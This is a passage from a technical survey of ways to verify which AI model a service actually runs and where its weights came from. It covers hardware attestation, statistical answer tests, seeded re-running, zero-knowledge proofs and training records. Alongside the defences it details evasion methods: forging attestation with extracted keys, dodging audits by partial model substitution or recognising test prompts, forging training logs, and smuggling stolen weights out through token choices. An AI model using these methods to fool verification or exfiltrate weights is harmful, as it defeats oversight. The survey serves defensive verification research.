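The vendors have described their products fairly, but this doesn't help a verifier who suspects the operator. A regulator checking whether a company runs the model it declared has to treat that company as a possible attacker, and the company may own the building that houses the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes TEEs as protecting data even from the hardware's owner, which overstates the protection offered by the server products in the table. It does say, however, that TEEs need more research before regulators can rely on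 them for AI processors. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) recommends that any claim of physical resistance state which attacks were tested, which were mitigated and which were out of scope. Regulators could ask the same of AI companies that offer hardware evidence.

### Proving where a machine is

Standard attestation shows which software is running but not where the machine is. If the verifier knew that the machine was in a guarded data centre run by a trustworthy operator, the physical attacks would matter much less. Most proposed remedies try to establish this.

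*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the TEE's report with evidence from a TPM in the same server. The cloud company certifies its own TPMs, so a TPM's signature shows that the TPM belongs to that company. Both the report and the TPM evidence contain measurements of the same start-up, and the verifier compares them. If an operator runs the service on a machine at home and passes along TPM evidence from a rented cloud server, the measurements should not match. In a version for customers who rent a whole physical server, the protected virtual machine also puts the TPM-backed key into its own report. The prototype runs on Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP can't yet support the method because it lacks registers for measurements taken after launch.

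The security proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures, but TEE.fail lets an attacker forge them with a key taken from a machine at home. The attacker could rent a cloud server, obtain genuine TPM evidence from it, and forge a matching Intel report, so comparing measurements may not be enough.

*TEE Anchor* avoids this problem by having an organisation, such as a cloud company or a bank, sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The verifier first checks the ordinary attestation, then checks that its identifier matches the one in the certificate. An attacker who has stolen a key from a machine at home fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to a different identifier. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

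The method depends on the organisation's physical security and does not cover tampering before the machine arrived. This matters for Milan, because a previous owner could have copied the root secret before selling the server. The certificate would then cover a chip whose reports the previous owner can forge.

Intel has published a similar format, in which a machine's owner signs for the machine, but it works only with Intel's TEEs. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that identifies them in SEV-SNP reports. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations, keeps a shared public register of chips and their locations. Its methods include physical inspection by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and each new entry needs a majority vote. These checks are slower and more expensive than a certificate, but they better suit a verifier who doesn't trust the machine's owner, because the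 owner isn't the only one vouching for the location.

### Which governance uses survive

The remedies require the verifier to trust another party, so their value depends on who that party is. Suppose the hospital suspects its provider, which rents protected virtual machines from a large cloud company. The provider has no access to the servers, and the cloud company has little to gain from helping it cheat, so hardware evidence still works well if the hospital also checks that the machine belongs to the cloud company. The hospital should reject Milan processors, and it should be more careful if the provider rents whole physical servers, since the provider may then control the host software.

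Hardware evidence also remains useful to a company that wants to protect itself. It can show that a remote intruder hasn't swapped the company's weights or that an employee hasn't deployed the wrong model by mistake. Someone with only a network connection can't carry out physical attacks.

A compromised TEE is a serious problem for uses that depend on keeping secrets from its operator. A developer may send encrypted weights to someone else's servers, or a model owner may let an auditor's software test the weights inside a TEE that the auditor operates. Both rely on the TEE to keep the weights secret, but an operator who can read protected memory may be able to copy them without the owner noticing.

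The hardest case is a regulator checking a developer that runs its own data centre. The developer controls the machines, would endorse them itself, and can afford far more than $1,000 of equipment, so valid receipts are weak evidence of compliance. They might still deter cheating, because forging them takes deliberate fraud, probably by several employees, any of whom could report it. A regulator could strengthen the evidence by registering each processor and looking for any whose reports cover more answers than one machine could compute. This would make it harder to use one extracted key for a whole fleet, but a developer could extract a key from every machine.

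Few regulators could try this yet with the largest services. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon both sell TEEs to cloud customers, but neither offers attested inference through its main AI model service (Vertex AI and Bedrock, respectively).

Verification between rival states would be even harder, because a government has more resources than a company and can order its staff to keep quiet. The verifying state would need either lasting physical control over the other side's machines or checks that don't rely on trusted hardware, such as recomputing a sample of the answers.

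## Checking the model from its outputs and computation

Some verifiers can't rely on trusted hardware. A regulator may suspect the company that owns the machines, and many customers buy answers from services that attest nothing. These verifiers can still test which model is answering, either by studying the answers or by redoing some of the computation.

| Method | What the verifier must hold | What a pass supports | What can escape |
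|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers statistically | Answers from a trusted copy of the model | The service's answers to these prompts resemble the model's | Mild compression, partial substitution, providers that recognise the test |
| Secret word patterns in summaries | A secret key, and access to the model during set-up | The claimed model probably wrote the summary | Another model writing the answer |
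| Re-running with the same random numbers | The weights, question, answer, random seed and sampling code | The model would have chosen nearly all of these words | Very small changes, and answers nobody re-ran |
| Matching internal values | The weights, question and answer, and values the provider recorded | The model processed this text | Text that something else wrote |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A published commitment to the model, the question, the answer and the proof | The provider holds a computation that fits the committed model | Errors below a set tolerance |

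### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this on several open models. The models could name their family or developer, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also put "You are LLaMA" in the hidden system prompt, and another company's model will then usually answer that it is LLaMA.

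A better test compares many answers from the service with many from a copy that the verifier trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent 25 prompts to each side about ten times and collected short completions. For any two completions of the same prompt, they counted the positions with the same token (a word or part of a word). If S is the average count, the distance between the two sides is

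distance = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

Suppose that reference completions match one another at 6 positions on average, the service's completions match one another at 6.2, and completions from opposite sides match at only 5.1. The distance is then 6 + 6.2 − 2 × 5.1 = 2. If both sides run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. To judge whether 2 is large, the verifier shuffles all the completions into two random groups, recomputes the distance, and repeats this many times. The service fails if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original.

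In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test's median chance of detecting the change was 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per service. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. With a 5% error rate, one or two faithful services out of 31 would fail by chance, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. Some services differed more from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have.

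*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compares models by their one-word answers. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 returned 47 most often and Llama 3.3 returned 53 most often. Bruckner put ten such questions (a colour, a city, a coin flip) in four languages to 165 models, for $34.44 in total. The distance between two samples of answers ranges from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. It was typically 0.14 for two samples from the same model and 0.46 for samples from different models.

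With all 40 combinations of question and language, and the threshold set so that both kinds of error are equally common, the test rejects 7.3% of true claims about a model and accepts 7.3% of false ones. With about 120 queries, both rates are 10.6%. If 5% of services run the wrong model, only 40% of the services that fail the 7.3% test are running the wrong model (0.05 × 0.927 / (0.05 × 0.927 + 0.95 × 0.073)). These error rates come from comparing every model with every other, but a cheating provider would choose a close relative of the advertised model, which is harder to tell apart from it.

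### How often services deviate

Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers' versions differed by more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models do. The largest gap, 0.716, was between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B. In one anomaly, answers from Palmyra X5, a proprietary model from the company Writer, were as close to those of the open model Qwen3 235B as two samples from one model usually are.

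Unofficial resellers are another source of deviations. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three of them. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed from the official models' on a mathematics test and a science test. The paper cautions that passing the test wouldn't certify a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

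These figures count deviations, and many deviations have innocent causes. In *DiFR*'s comparison of Llama 3.1 8B providers, Groq's answers were consistent with the near-full precision it advertised, and SiliconFlow's with its advertised 8 bits. Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but both used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the gap. A bug at Anthropic once degraded its own service for weeks by keeping the most likely tokens from being chosen. Nobody can tell from such measurements how often providers substitute models on purpose.

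### Passing the test while cheating

Cai and colleagues looked for ways a provider could pass the tests, and found that mild compression defeated several of them. Software trained to recognise a model's style can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing, on separating four models from their own 8-bit copies. Compression barely changed benchmark scores either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits.

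A provider can also avoid detection by answering most requests with the real model and the rest with a cheaper one. When a compressed copy wrote 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the provider in about 5% of trials, the same rate as for an honest provider. The test pools all the answers, so the real model's answers dilute the evidence from the compressed copy's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this case by estimating what share of requests went to a different model.

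The simplest way for a provider to cheat is to recognise the audit, by keeping a list of well-known test questions and sending those to the real model. Bruckner's defence is to reword the questions, since nobody can list every way of asking for a random colour, but Bruckner hasn't yet tested whether rewording leaves the pattern of answers unchanged. A provider could get around this defence more cheaply by using the real model for every request with a very short answer, since one-word answers cost almost nothing to produce, and a cheaper model for the long ones.

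If the provider returns log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token was, tests can use them as well as the text. Cai and colleagues consider them much stronger evidence than text, because even small changes to the weights alter them. Log probabilities still vary somewhat with the hardware and software, and the verifier needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Four of the 11 providers Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned no log probabilities.

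### A secret that the auditor holds

A provider that cooperates can make the test much harder to fake. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the short reasoning summaries many models now show with their answers. Before launch, the auditor gets access to each model the provider plans to offer. The auditor uses a secret key to pick a different set of tokens for each model, then trains a small adapter that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. The provider can call the adapter but can't read the key, the token sets or the adapter's weights.

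Later the auditor needs only a published summary and the name of the claimed model. Suppose a model's secret set normally makes up 25% of the tokens in a summary, and the adapter raises this to 40%. A 200-token summary would then contain about 80 tokens from the set if the claimed model wrote it, and about 50 otherwise. Chance moves these counts by only six or seven, so the two cases are easy to distinguish.

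Passing the check is evidence only about the summary, so a provider could have a cheap model write the long answer and the right model write the short summary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that evidence about the answer itself would require something more, such as attestation. They also count a compressed copy as the same model, so they treat detecting compression as a separate task. Rewriting the summary with another model can weaken the signal.

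### Running the computation again

Someone who holds the weights can run the model on the same question and compare the answers, but requiring an exact match would reject even honest providers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of two models, with randomness switched off so that the model always chose its top-scoring token. The answers never matched exactly.

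The cause is the order-dependent rounding that also makes training runs hard to repeat exactly. On a busy server, the order of the additions depends partly on how many other customers' requests the GPU is handling. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model, asked the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, gave 80 different answers. The rounding differences change the choice of token only when two tokens have almost equal scores, but once one token differs, the model generates the rest of the answer from a different text.

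In DiFR, the verifier therefore feeds the question and the provider's answer through the model in one pass instead of writing a new answer. This gives the model's scores for the next token at every position, so one disagreement can't spoil the rest of the comparison. Reading a finished text this way is also typically three to five times faster than writing one.

Services normally choose tokens partly at random, so an unusual token could come from chance or from a different model. But software derives its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. One common method computes ℓ + T × g for each token and chooses the token with the highest total. Here ℓ is the token's score, g is a random number drawn for that token, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

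Suppose T is 1, the model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 1.5, and the seed yields random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9. Adding these gives totals of 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider answers "no". The verifier's machine rounds differently and gets scores of 2.01 and 1.49, for totals of 2.11 and 2.39, but "no" still has the higher total. If the provider had answered "yes", DiFR would count the 0.28 gap between the totals as evidence against it. With a shared seed, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens match the verifier's choice, and the gaps on the others are usually small. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

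The DiFR experiments covered three models, with about a million tokens per set-up. Results are given as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch from a faulty set-up looks worse than a randomly chosen honest batch, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. On the hardest model, Qwen3 30B, the AUC was 0.9993, or 0.977 if false alarms must stay below 1% of honest batches. Subtler changes took more text to detect. By the stricter measure, storing some of the model's intermediate results in 8 bits gave 0.93 at 3,000 tokens and 1.0 at 10,000. DiFR did not detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 on Qwen3 30B even at 10,000 tokens, at least with the default scoring.

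The shared seed also closes a loophole in tests that measure how surprising the tokens are on average. A provider with a compressed model can adjust the temperature until the average looks right. In the researchers' experiments, this made such tests little better than guessing, while DiFR still detected the compression.

The verifier needs the weights, the question, the answer, the seed and the provider's sampling code. The customer should set the seed, because a provider that chose it freely could search for one that makes a bad answer look right. Anyone can check an open model today without a seed by asking for answers at temperature zero, but a provider could reserve the real model for those requests. Only the developer or an auditor with a copy of the weights can check a closed model.

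### Why matching internal values proves less

A provider can also record some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text, and send them in compressed form with the answer. The verifier runs the model over the same text and compares the activations. A version of DiFR that works this way detected 4-bit compression of the model with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and it needs no seed.

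But a match shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. An employee or a cheap model could write a paragraph, and the provider could then run it through the advertised model once and send the recorded activations with it. Those activations would match perfectly. *DiFR* calls such a match proof that the output is reconstructable, as opposed to proof that the model generated it.

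The researchers' own figures suggest that a cheating provider could save more than half its costs, although they argue that it gains little because it still has to run the advertised model to get valid activations. If the cheap model that writes the text costs a tenth as much to run, and having the advertised model read the finished text costs between a fifth and a third as much as having it write the text, the provider pays 30 to 43% of the honest cost. The seed-based check doesn't have this weakness, because the cheap model's tokens would often differ from those that the advertised model picks with the same random numbers.

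### How many answers to check

A verifier can detect model substitution by re-running a random sample of answers. If a provider substitutes another model on 5% of requests, each random audit has a 95% chance of checking an answer from the right model, so 60 audits catch at least one substitution with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This probability hardly depends on total traffic, so 60 audits are as informative for a billion requests as for a million.

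At a substitution rate f, a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution requires ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) audits, or roughly 3 / f. That is 299 audits for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At the 20% rate where the pooled test failed, 14 audits would be enough, because each answer is checked separately and genuine answers don't dilute the result.

This arithmetic assumes that the check always recognises a substituted answer. If it misses half of them, 60 audits catch at least one substitution with probability 1 − 0.975^60, about 78%. Misses are more likely on short answers because they give the check fewer tokens to judge. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an honest provider has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 audits. The verifier should therefore count alarms instead of acting on the first. An honest provider would cause 0.6 alarms on average, and a provider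 that substitutes 5% of the time would cause about 3.6 if the check missed no substitutions.

The auditor must also randomly choose which answers to check, and the provider must not learn the choice until the answers are final. A provider that can predict which requests the auditor will check can cheat on all the others without being caught in any number of audits.

### Catching stolen weights

Companies can also use re-running to detect theft of their model weights. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls a company's inference server and hides the weights inside ordinary answers, for example by choosing between similar words according to a secret code. If the weights take up a terabyte and the service sends out a terabyte of text a day, the theft could take as little as a day.

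In their design, the company logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate, isolated server re-runs a random sample. To avoid being flagged, an attacker can use only tokens that an honest run might have produced. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 98% of positions allow just one such token. If the remaining 2% allow two each, the attacker can send at most 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if any token from a vocabulary of 150,000 were allowed. The limit they measured on a real model, Qwen3 30B, was looser than this simplified estimate, but the check still left the attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity, with a false-positive rate below 1%, and stretched the one-day theft to more than 200 days.

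The sample can be small. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day. If 1% of them carry stolen data, checking 100,000 a day, or 0.02%, would find about 1,000 of them.

For the design to work, the logs must be tamper-evident, the checking server must be sound, the random selection must stay secret, and the attacker must have no other way to send data out. A company can arrange these conditions for itself, but an outsider usually can't. A regulator who got the logs from a company under suspicion, for example, would first have to establish that they were complete.

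### Proofs for people without the weights

Customers of closed models can't re-run them because they don't have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof might help, since it shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But these proofs have been slow to produce. *DiFR* cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. Most systems also prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while real services use rounded decimals. The two versions sometimes choose different tokens, and an honest provider then can't produce a proof.

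Song (November 2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, works with the model as the service actually runs it:

1. The provider publishes a commitment called model_id, which fixes the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them.
2. The service answers normally while software records the intermediate results.
3. After the answer, the provider commits to this record. A random draw that depends on the commitment then selects some blocks of the computation and some tokens.
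4. The proof shows that the selected blocks are correct to within rounding error, and that the selected tokens follow the sampling rule.

A verifier with an ordinary computer learns that the provider holds a record of a computation that fits model_id and produced this answer to this request. The verifier also learns that the faulty share of the computation and of the tokens is below a public threshold. The proof doesn't show which machine did the work or when. Song argues that this doesn't matter, because constructing a valid record afterwards takes at least as much work as answering honestly.

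With the default threshold of one half, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every answer and still pass. The threshold is this high because a lower one requires more samples. If half of the record is faulty, each sample has a one-in-two chance of missing the faults. A dishonest provider can also retry in private, changing some detail each time to get a new set of samples, and Song allows for 2^64 attempts. To keep the chance of ever succeeding below 2^−40, a single attempt must pass with a probability of at most 2^−104, which takes about 105 samples. The system draws 105 from each of three pools, 315 in all. With a threshold of 10%, each sample would miss the faults nine times out of ten, so the system would need 2,073 samples in all, and proving would take about 6.6 times as much work.

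Song defends the default threshold by arguing that realistic cheating affects much of the computation. In tests on a small model, compressing the weights to 4 bits put 68% of the computation outside the tolerance, and substituting another model put 82% outside. Both figures reached 100% under a stricter rule that also counts a block as faulty if the blocks feeding it were. A cheater who stayed at 49% would have to keep two models loaded and could save at most half the cost. That is still a large saving, so a customer who wants to rule out partial substitution needs a lower threshold.

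Checks can also miss skipped computation when the input is long. A model reading 32,768 tokens gives most of them almost no weight, and skipping those tokens changes the result by less than rounding does. In Song's tests, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to skip could have saved 52–55% of the computation while staying within the check's tolerance. Recording one more number at each step would reduce the savings to 33–37%.

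Proving is slow even for tiny models. With all 315 samples, a proof for one answer from Qwen3 0.6B took 3,878 seconds on a gaming GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the answer itself. A faster mode needs 153 samples because an outside auditor supplies the random draw after the provider has committed, so the provider gains nothing from private retries. This mode accepts a larger chance of error (2^−20) and took 570 seconds on a workstation GPU, about 103 times as long as the answer. The proof was 8 megabytes, and a CPU checked it in 11 seconds. Song also ran the method on a model with 4 billion parameters, but with only six samples, far too few for a real guarantee. To limit the computation, Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers, which would make proving take roughly as much computation as serving.

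The customer also has to know what model_id stands for. A developer that committed to a cheap model from the start could give a valid proof for every answer. The published digest of a closed model has the same problem, and the main remedy would again be an independent auditor with access to the weights.

### Adding these checks to an attested link

Inference receipts can't expose a program that secretly forwards questions to a cheaper model, or a provider that forges its evidence with a stolen hardware key. An auditor who holds the weights with digest h and re-runs the answer through them would detect both without reading the program's code or trusting the chip, because another model's answer wouldn't be consistent with those weights.

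Receipts help the auditor in return, because they cover every answer, while an auditor re-runs only a few. A receipt also fixes the hashes of the question and answer before the audit, so a provider can't hand over a cleaned-up log, and h identifies the weights to load. To let an auditor re-run answers generated at non-zero temperatures, receipts would have to record the seed and sampling settings, which the Attested Inference Receipt currently leaves out. The auditor would also need the text itself, which may be confidential. A hospital, for example, could remove patients' details from its questions before sending them to the provider, then give the auditor those questions and their answers.

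Combining receipts with re-run answers can greatly lower the estimated chance of cheating. In the earlier example, where half of cheating providers could forge receipts, a valid receipt lowered the hospital's estimate from 10% to about 5%. If an auditor then re-runs 60 random answers and finds nothing wrong, the estimate drops to about 0.3%, assuming a cheating provider would substitute 5% of answers. The re-runs help because the two kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. A provider with a stolen hardware key can forge receipts, but the key doesn't help against an auditor who recomputes the answers.

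A zero-knowledge proof can serve the same purpose for a closed model, though someone with access to the weights would have to confirm that model_id and h refer to the same weights. Statistical tests are an easy way to get a first warning of problems with services that offer neither receipts nor weights.

Like receipts, these methods don't show how the developer trained the model. If the weights were trained on banned data, an auditor who reruns the model will still get the same answers, and the provider can still prove that it used those weights. Proofs of the training run are a separate technique.

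Statistical tests can provide weak evidence of a model's ancestry. In Bruckner's data, the model whose answers were most similar to a given model's belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. But further training can erase the resemblance. One NVIDIA model built from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

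## Where the weights came from when training was not attested

A verifier who has established that weights with digest h produced an answer may still want to know the model's lineage: who trained the weights, on what data, from which earlier model, and with how much computing power. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a company can use only licensed data and modest computing power and still have started from a model it had no right to use. Receipts establish none of the four, since the same weights give valid receipts whatever their history.

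### Three disputed origins

Suppose a thief copies a developer's weights and serves them from a genuine TEE. Every receipt is valid, and the isolation helps the thief because nobody else with access to the machine can inspect the weights and recognise them. The developer can hash its own file and compare the result with the h in the thief's receipts, and a match would be hard to explain away. But changing a single weight or quantizing the model gives a new digest, so this check catches only thieves who serve the file unchanged. The thief can also sign a record for the stolen file with a new key, and that signature will verify as well as the developer's. If two signers have records for the same digest, independent timestamps at least show which record is older. Sharif lists weight theft among the threats to AI developers and dates the first criminal conviction for AI-related economic espionage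 to January 2026.

Distillation, which trains one model on another model's answers, leaves even less for a digest to match. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too (*China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It also complained of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory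 (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

The two governments disagree about what happened and about whether it would be wrong. Attestation could help a little with the first question but not with the second. The teacher's own logs are the most direct evidence. Sharif cites a case from February 2026 in which three AI laboratories opened more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with a leading model. Such logs show that the answers were sent, but not what the recipients did with them. If each exchange ran to 1,000 tokens and all of them were used in training, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 1.3% of the 1.2 trillion in the sample corpus record in Sharif's draft. If the student's developer had signed such a record, the developer could prove that a given document was in the corpus, but the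 draft provides no way to prove that a document was absent. Editing one character of a copied answer would also change its hash.

The third case is an undisclosed base model. A company fine-tunes another developer's open weights and announces the result as its own work. Fine-tuning changes the digest, so it no longer matches the base model's, and the receipts correctly confirm that the company serves the model it announced. The base model matters to customers because its licence may restrict them and its flaws may carry over. Bruckner found a close match between the answers of Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B. Such a match can raise the question of an undisclosed base model but doesn't settle it, because similar answers can have other causes.

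### What a signature adds to a training claim

Sharif's lifecycle draft would fill these gaps with signed records. Its audit procedure checks the signatures and the hashes that link the records, but not whether the statements in them are true. The deployment record has a field for hardware evidence, but the records for the corpus and the weights don't. If a company signs a statement that it used no banned data, a successful audit shows only that the company made that statement.

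*TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, proposes similar signed declarations of training data, with hashes, licences and access times. The paper presents these as a way to detect poisoned data, but a hash can reveal only changes made after signing, not poisoned documents that were already in the data set. The paper also cautions that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

A signed denial can still be evidence, to the extent that guilty developers hesitate to sign one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer used banned data, and that developers with clean data always sign a denial. If a guilty developer signs falsely half the time, a signed denial lowers the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. If guilty developers always sign, it stays at 10%. If heavy penalties for false statements deter all but 5% of guilty developers from signing,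 it drops to about 0.6%. The cryptography is identical in all three cases. It helps a court impose the penalty by making the statement hard to disown, but the penalty is what deters guilty developers from signing.

A refusal to sign can be more informative than a signature. If half of guilty developers refuse, and one in ten developers with clean data also refuse, perhaps on legal advice, then a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.09), or 36%.

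Companies can build this caution into how they accept outside models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each incoming model. The gate is designed for cases where signed training records may be missing or unreliable. It scans files for malicious code, loads them in a restricted way, and quarantines models with too little evidence. The paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet.

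### Records made while the training runs

Evidence is stronger if it comes from something other than the developer's own account. The main options differ greatly in cost.

| Evidence | What it covers | Cost | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record signed by a training platform | Hashes of one job's data, starting model, settings and results | About 0.4 seconds per job | Anything that happened before the upload |
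| Property attestation in a TEE | Much the same, measured by attested software | Up to 5.9% more time for a small language model, on top of the TEE's own slowdown | Forgery by someone with physical access to the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each training step | That the new weights follow from the old ones and committed data | 882 seconds per step for 10.1 million parameters | Steps that the developer never submits |
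| Zero-knowledge proof of the finished model's score | How committed weights perform on text the auditor chose | 41 to 59 seconds for 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | The entire training history |

*AIBoMGen* is an example of the first kind. Developers upload their data, a starting model and settings through a locked-down interface, and the platform runs a fixed workflow and signs a record of the job. They can't run their own code, because that would let them falsify the record. This makes the platform less flexible, and the prototype supports only pre-approved TensorFlow jobs that classify or predict from tables and images. Making the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231, so it added about 3% to the shortest job and less than 0.2% to the longest. The paper suggests that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform.

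The platform checks the format of the data but not its quality, so it accepts a poisoned data set in the right format. The starting model is a bigger gap. A company could secretly train a model on banned data, upload it as the starting model, run five minutes of training on permitted data, and receive an accurate record of that short run. The record contains a hash of the uploaded model, so a careful verifier would ask for that model's record too. Linking such records automatically into a full lineage is still future work.

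*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trusted platform with a TEE that combines a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Its property attestation provides evidence that a model or data set has a stated property, without anyone having to reveal the model or the data. For training, the evidence contains hashes of the data set, the model's architecture, the settings, the tokenizer and the finished weights, along with the GPU's own report. For fine-tuning, it also contains the hash of the starting model, and for inference it contains the hashes of the question, the model and the answer. Each operation's output hash is the next one's input hash, so a verifier can join the operations into a chain.

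Training data made this difficult, because large data sets don't fit in protected memory. The program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and a dishonest host could swap a record after the program had hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record, together with its position number, as the program reads it for training. It multiplies the hashes together and keeps only the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so shuffling the records doesn't change the result. With a toy prime of 101 and record hashes of 5, 7 and 20, the result is 94 in every order. If the host replaces the last record with one whose hash is 21, the result becomes 28.

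Hashing a record took about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the operation, so the relative overhead is large only when each record needs little computation. Hashing slowed data set preprocessing by 60%, training GPT-2 (a 2019 model with 124 million parameters) by 5.9%, and fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters by about 2% at most. When the training data fit in protected memory, the overhead for GPT-2 was only about 0.01%. These figures are relative to the same TEE without PAL\*M, so the 10 to 13% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured for training inside a TEE would be additional.

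Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work, so their design doesn't cover the runs that regulators care about most. It also assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware, but a developer with its own data centre could, as TEE.fail showed. A hash of the corpus doesn't show what is in it. PAL\*M can attest to statistics computed over a data set, and one could add a program that counts the documents a public filter flags. The regulator could then trust that the count was computed correctly without seeing the corpus, but its accuracy would depend on the filter.

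### Why training logs were not proof

An earlier proposal, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021), has the developer keep a log of the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings used in between. To check part of the log, a verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next few training steps, and compares the result with the next saved set. The log was meant to settle ownership disputes, on the assumption that a thief who had only the final weights would need at least as much computation to make a convincing log as the original training took.

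The scheme had two weaknesses. GPUs round slightly differently from run to run, so the verifier had to accept any result within a set tolerance. To save time, the verifier also recomputed only the few largest updates from each pass through the data.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, exploited both. Their first attack draws a straight line from some starting weights to the stolen ones and saves points along it as if they were stages of training. The log gives a learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) of almost zero. Suppose one weight goes from 0 to 1 in 1,000 fake steps of 0.001, and the tolerance is 0.01. When the verifier repeats a step, the weight hardly moves, so the result differs from the log by 0.001, well within the tolerance. The thief does no training, and the data in the log can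 be random. This attack succeeded even when the verifier checked every step. The second attack puts five large, real updates into each pass through the data and fakes the rest. A verifier who checks only the five largest updates finds nothing wrong.

Measuring the error relative to the size of the update defeats the straight-line trick. In the example, an error of 0.001 on a step of 0.001 is a 100% error. Fang and colleagues found that this measure stopped all the attacks known at the time, but could not show that it would stop future ones. They concluded that nobody can make such logs provably secure without a better theory of how training works.

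A forged log would also undermine claims about data. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), if a developer could produce two valid logs that use different data and end in the same weights, the model would appear both to have learned from certain examples and not to have. A developer accused of using banned data could hand over the log that leaves it out.

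### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptographic proofs don't need a tolerance that a forger can exploit, but they are extremely slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects reported proving times. One system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years to prove, and a small language model today has about a hundred times as many parameters. Another system needed 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 parameters, though it also proved a privacy guarantee.

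Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by having the developer prove only how well the finished weights predict text chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The published times are sums of benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic inputs, not timings of one complete proof. Although the system's name refers to proof of training, two developers with completely different training data could prove the same score, and the paper warns against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of provenance.

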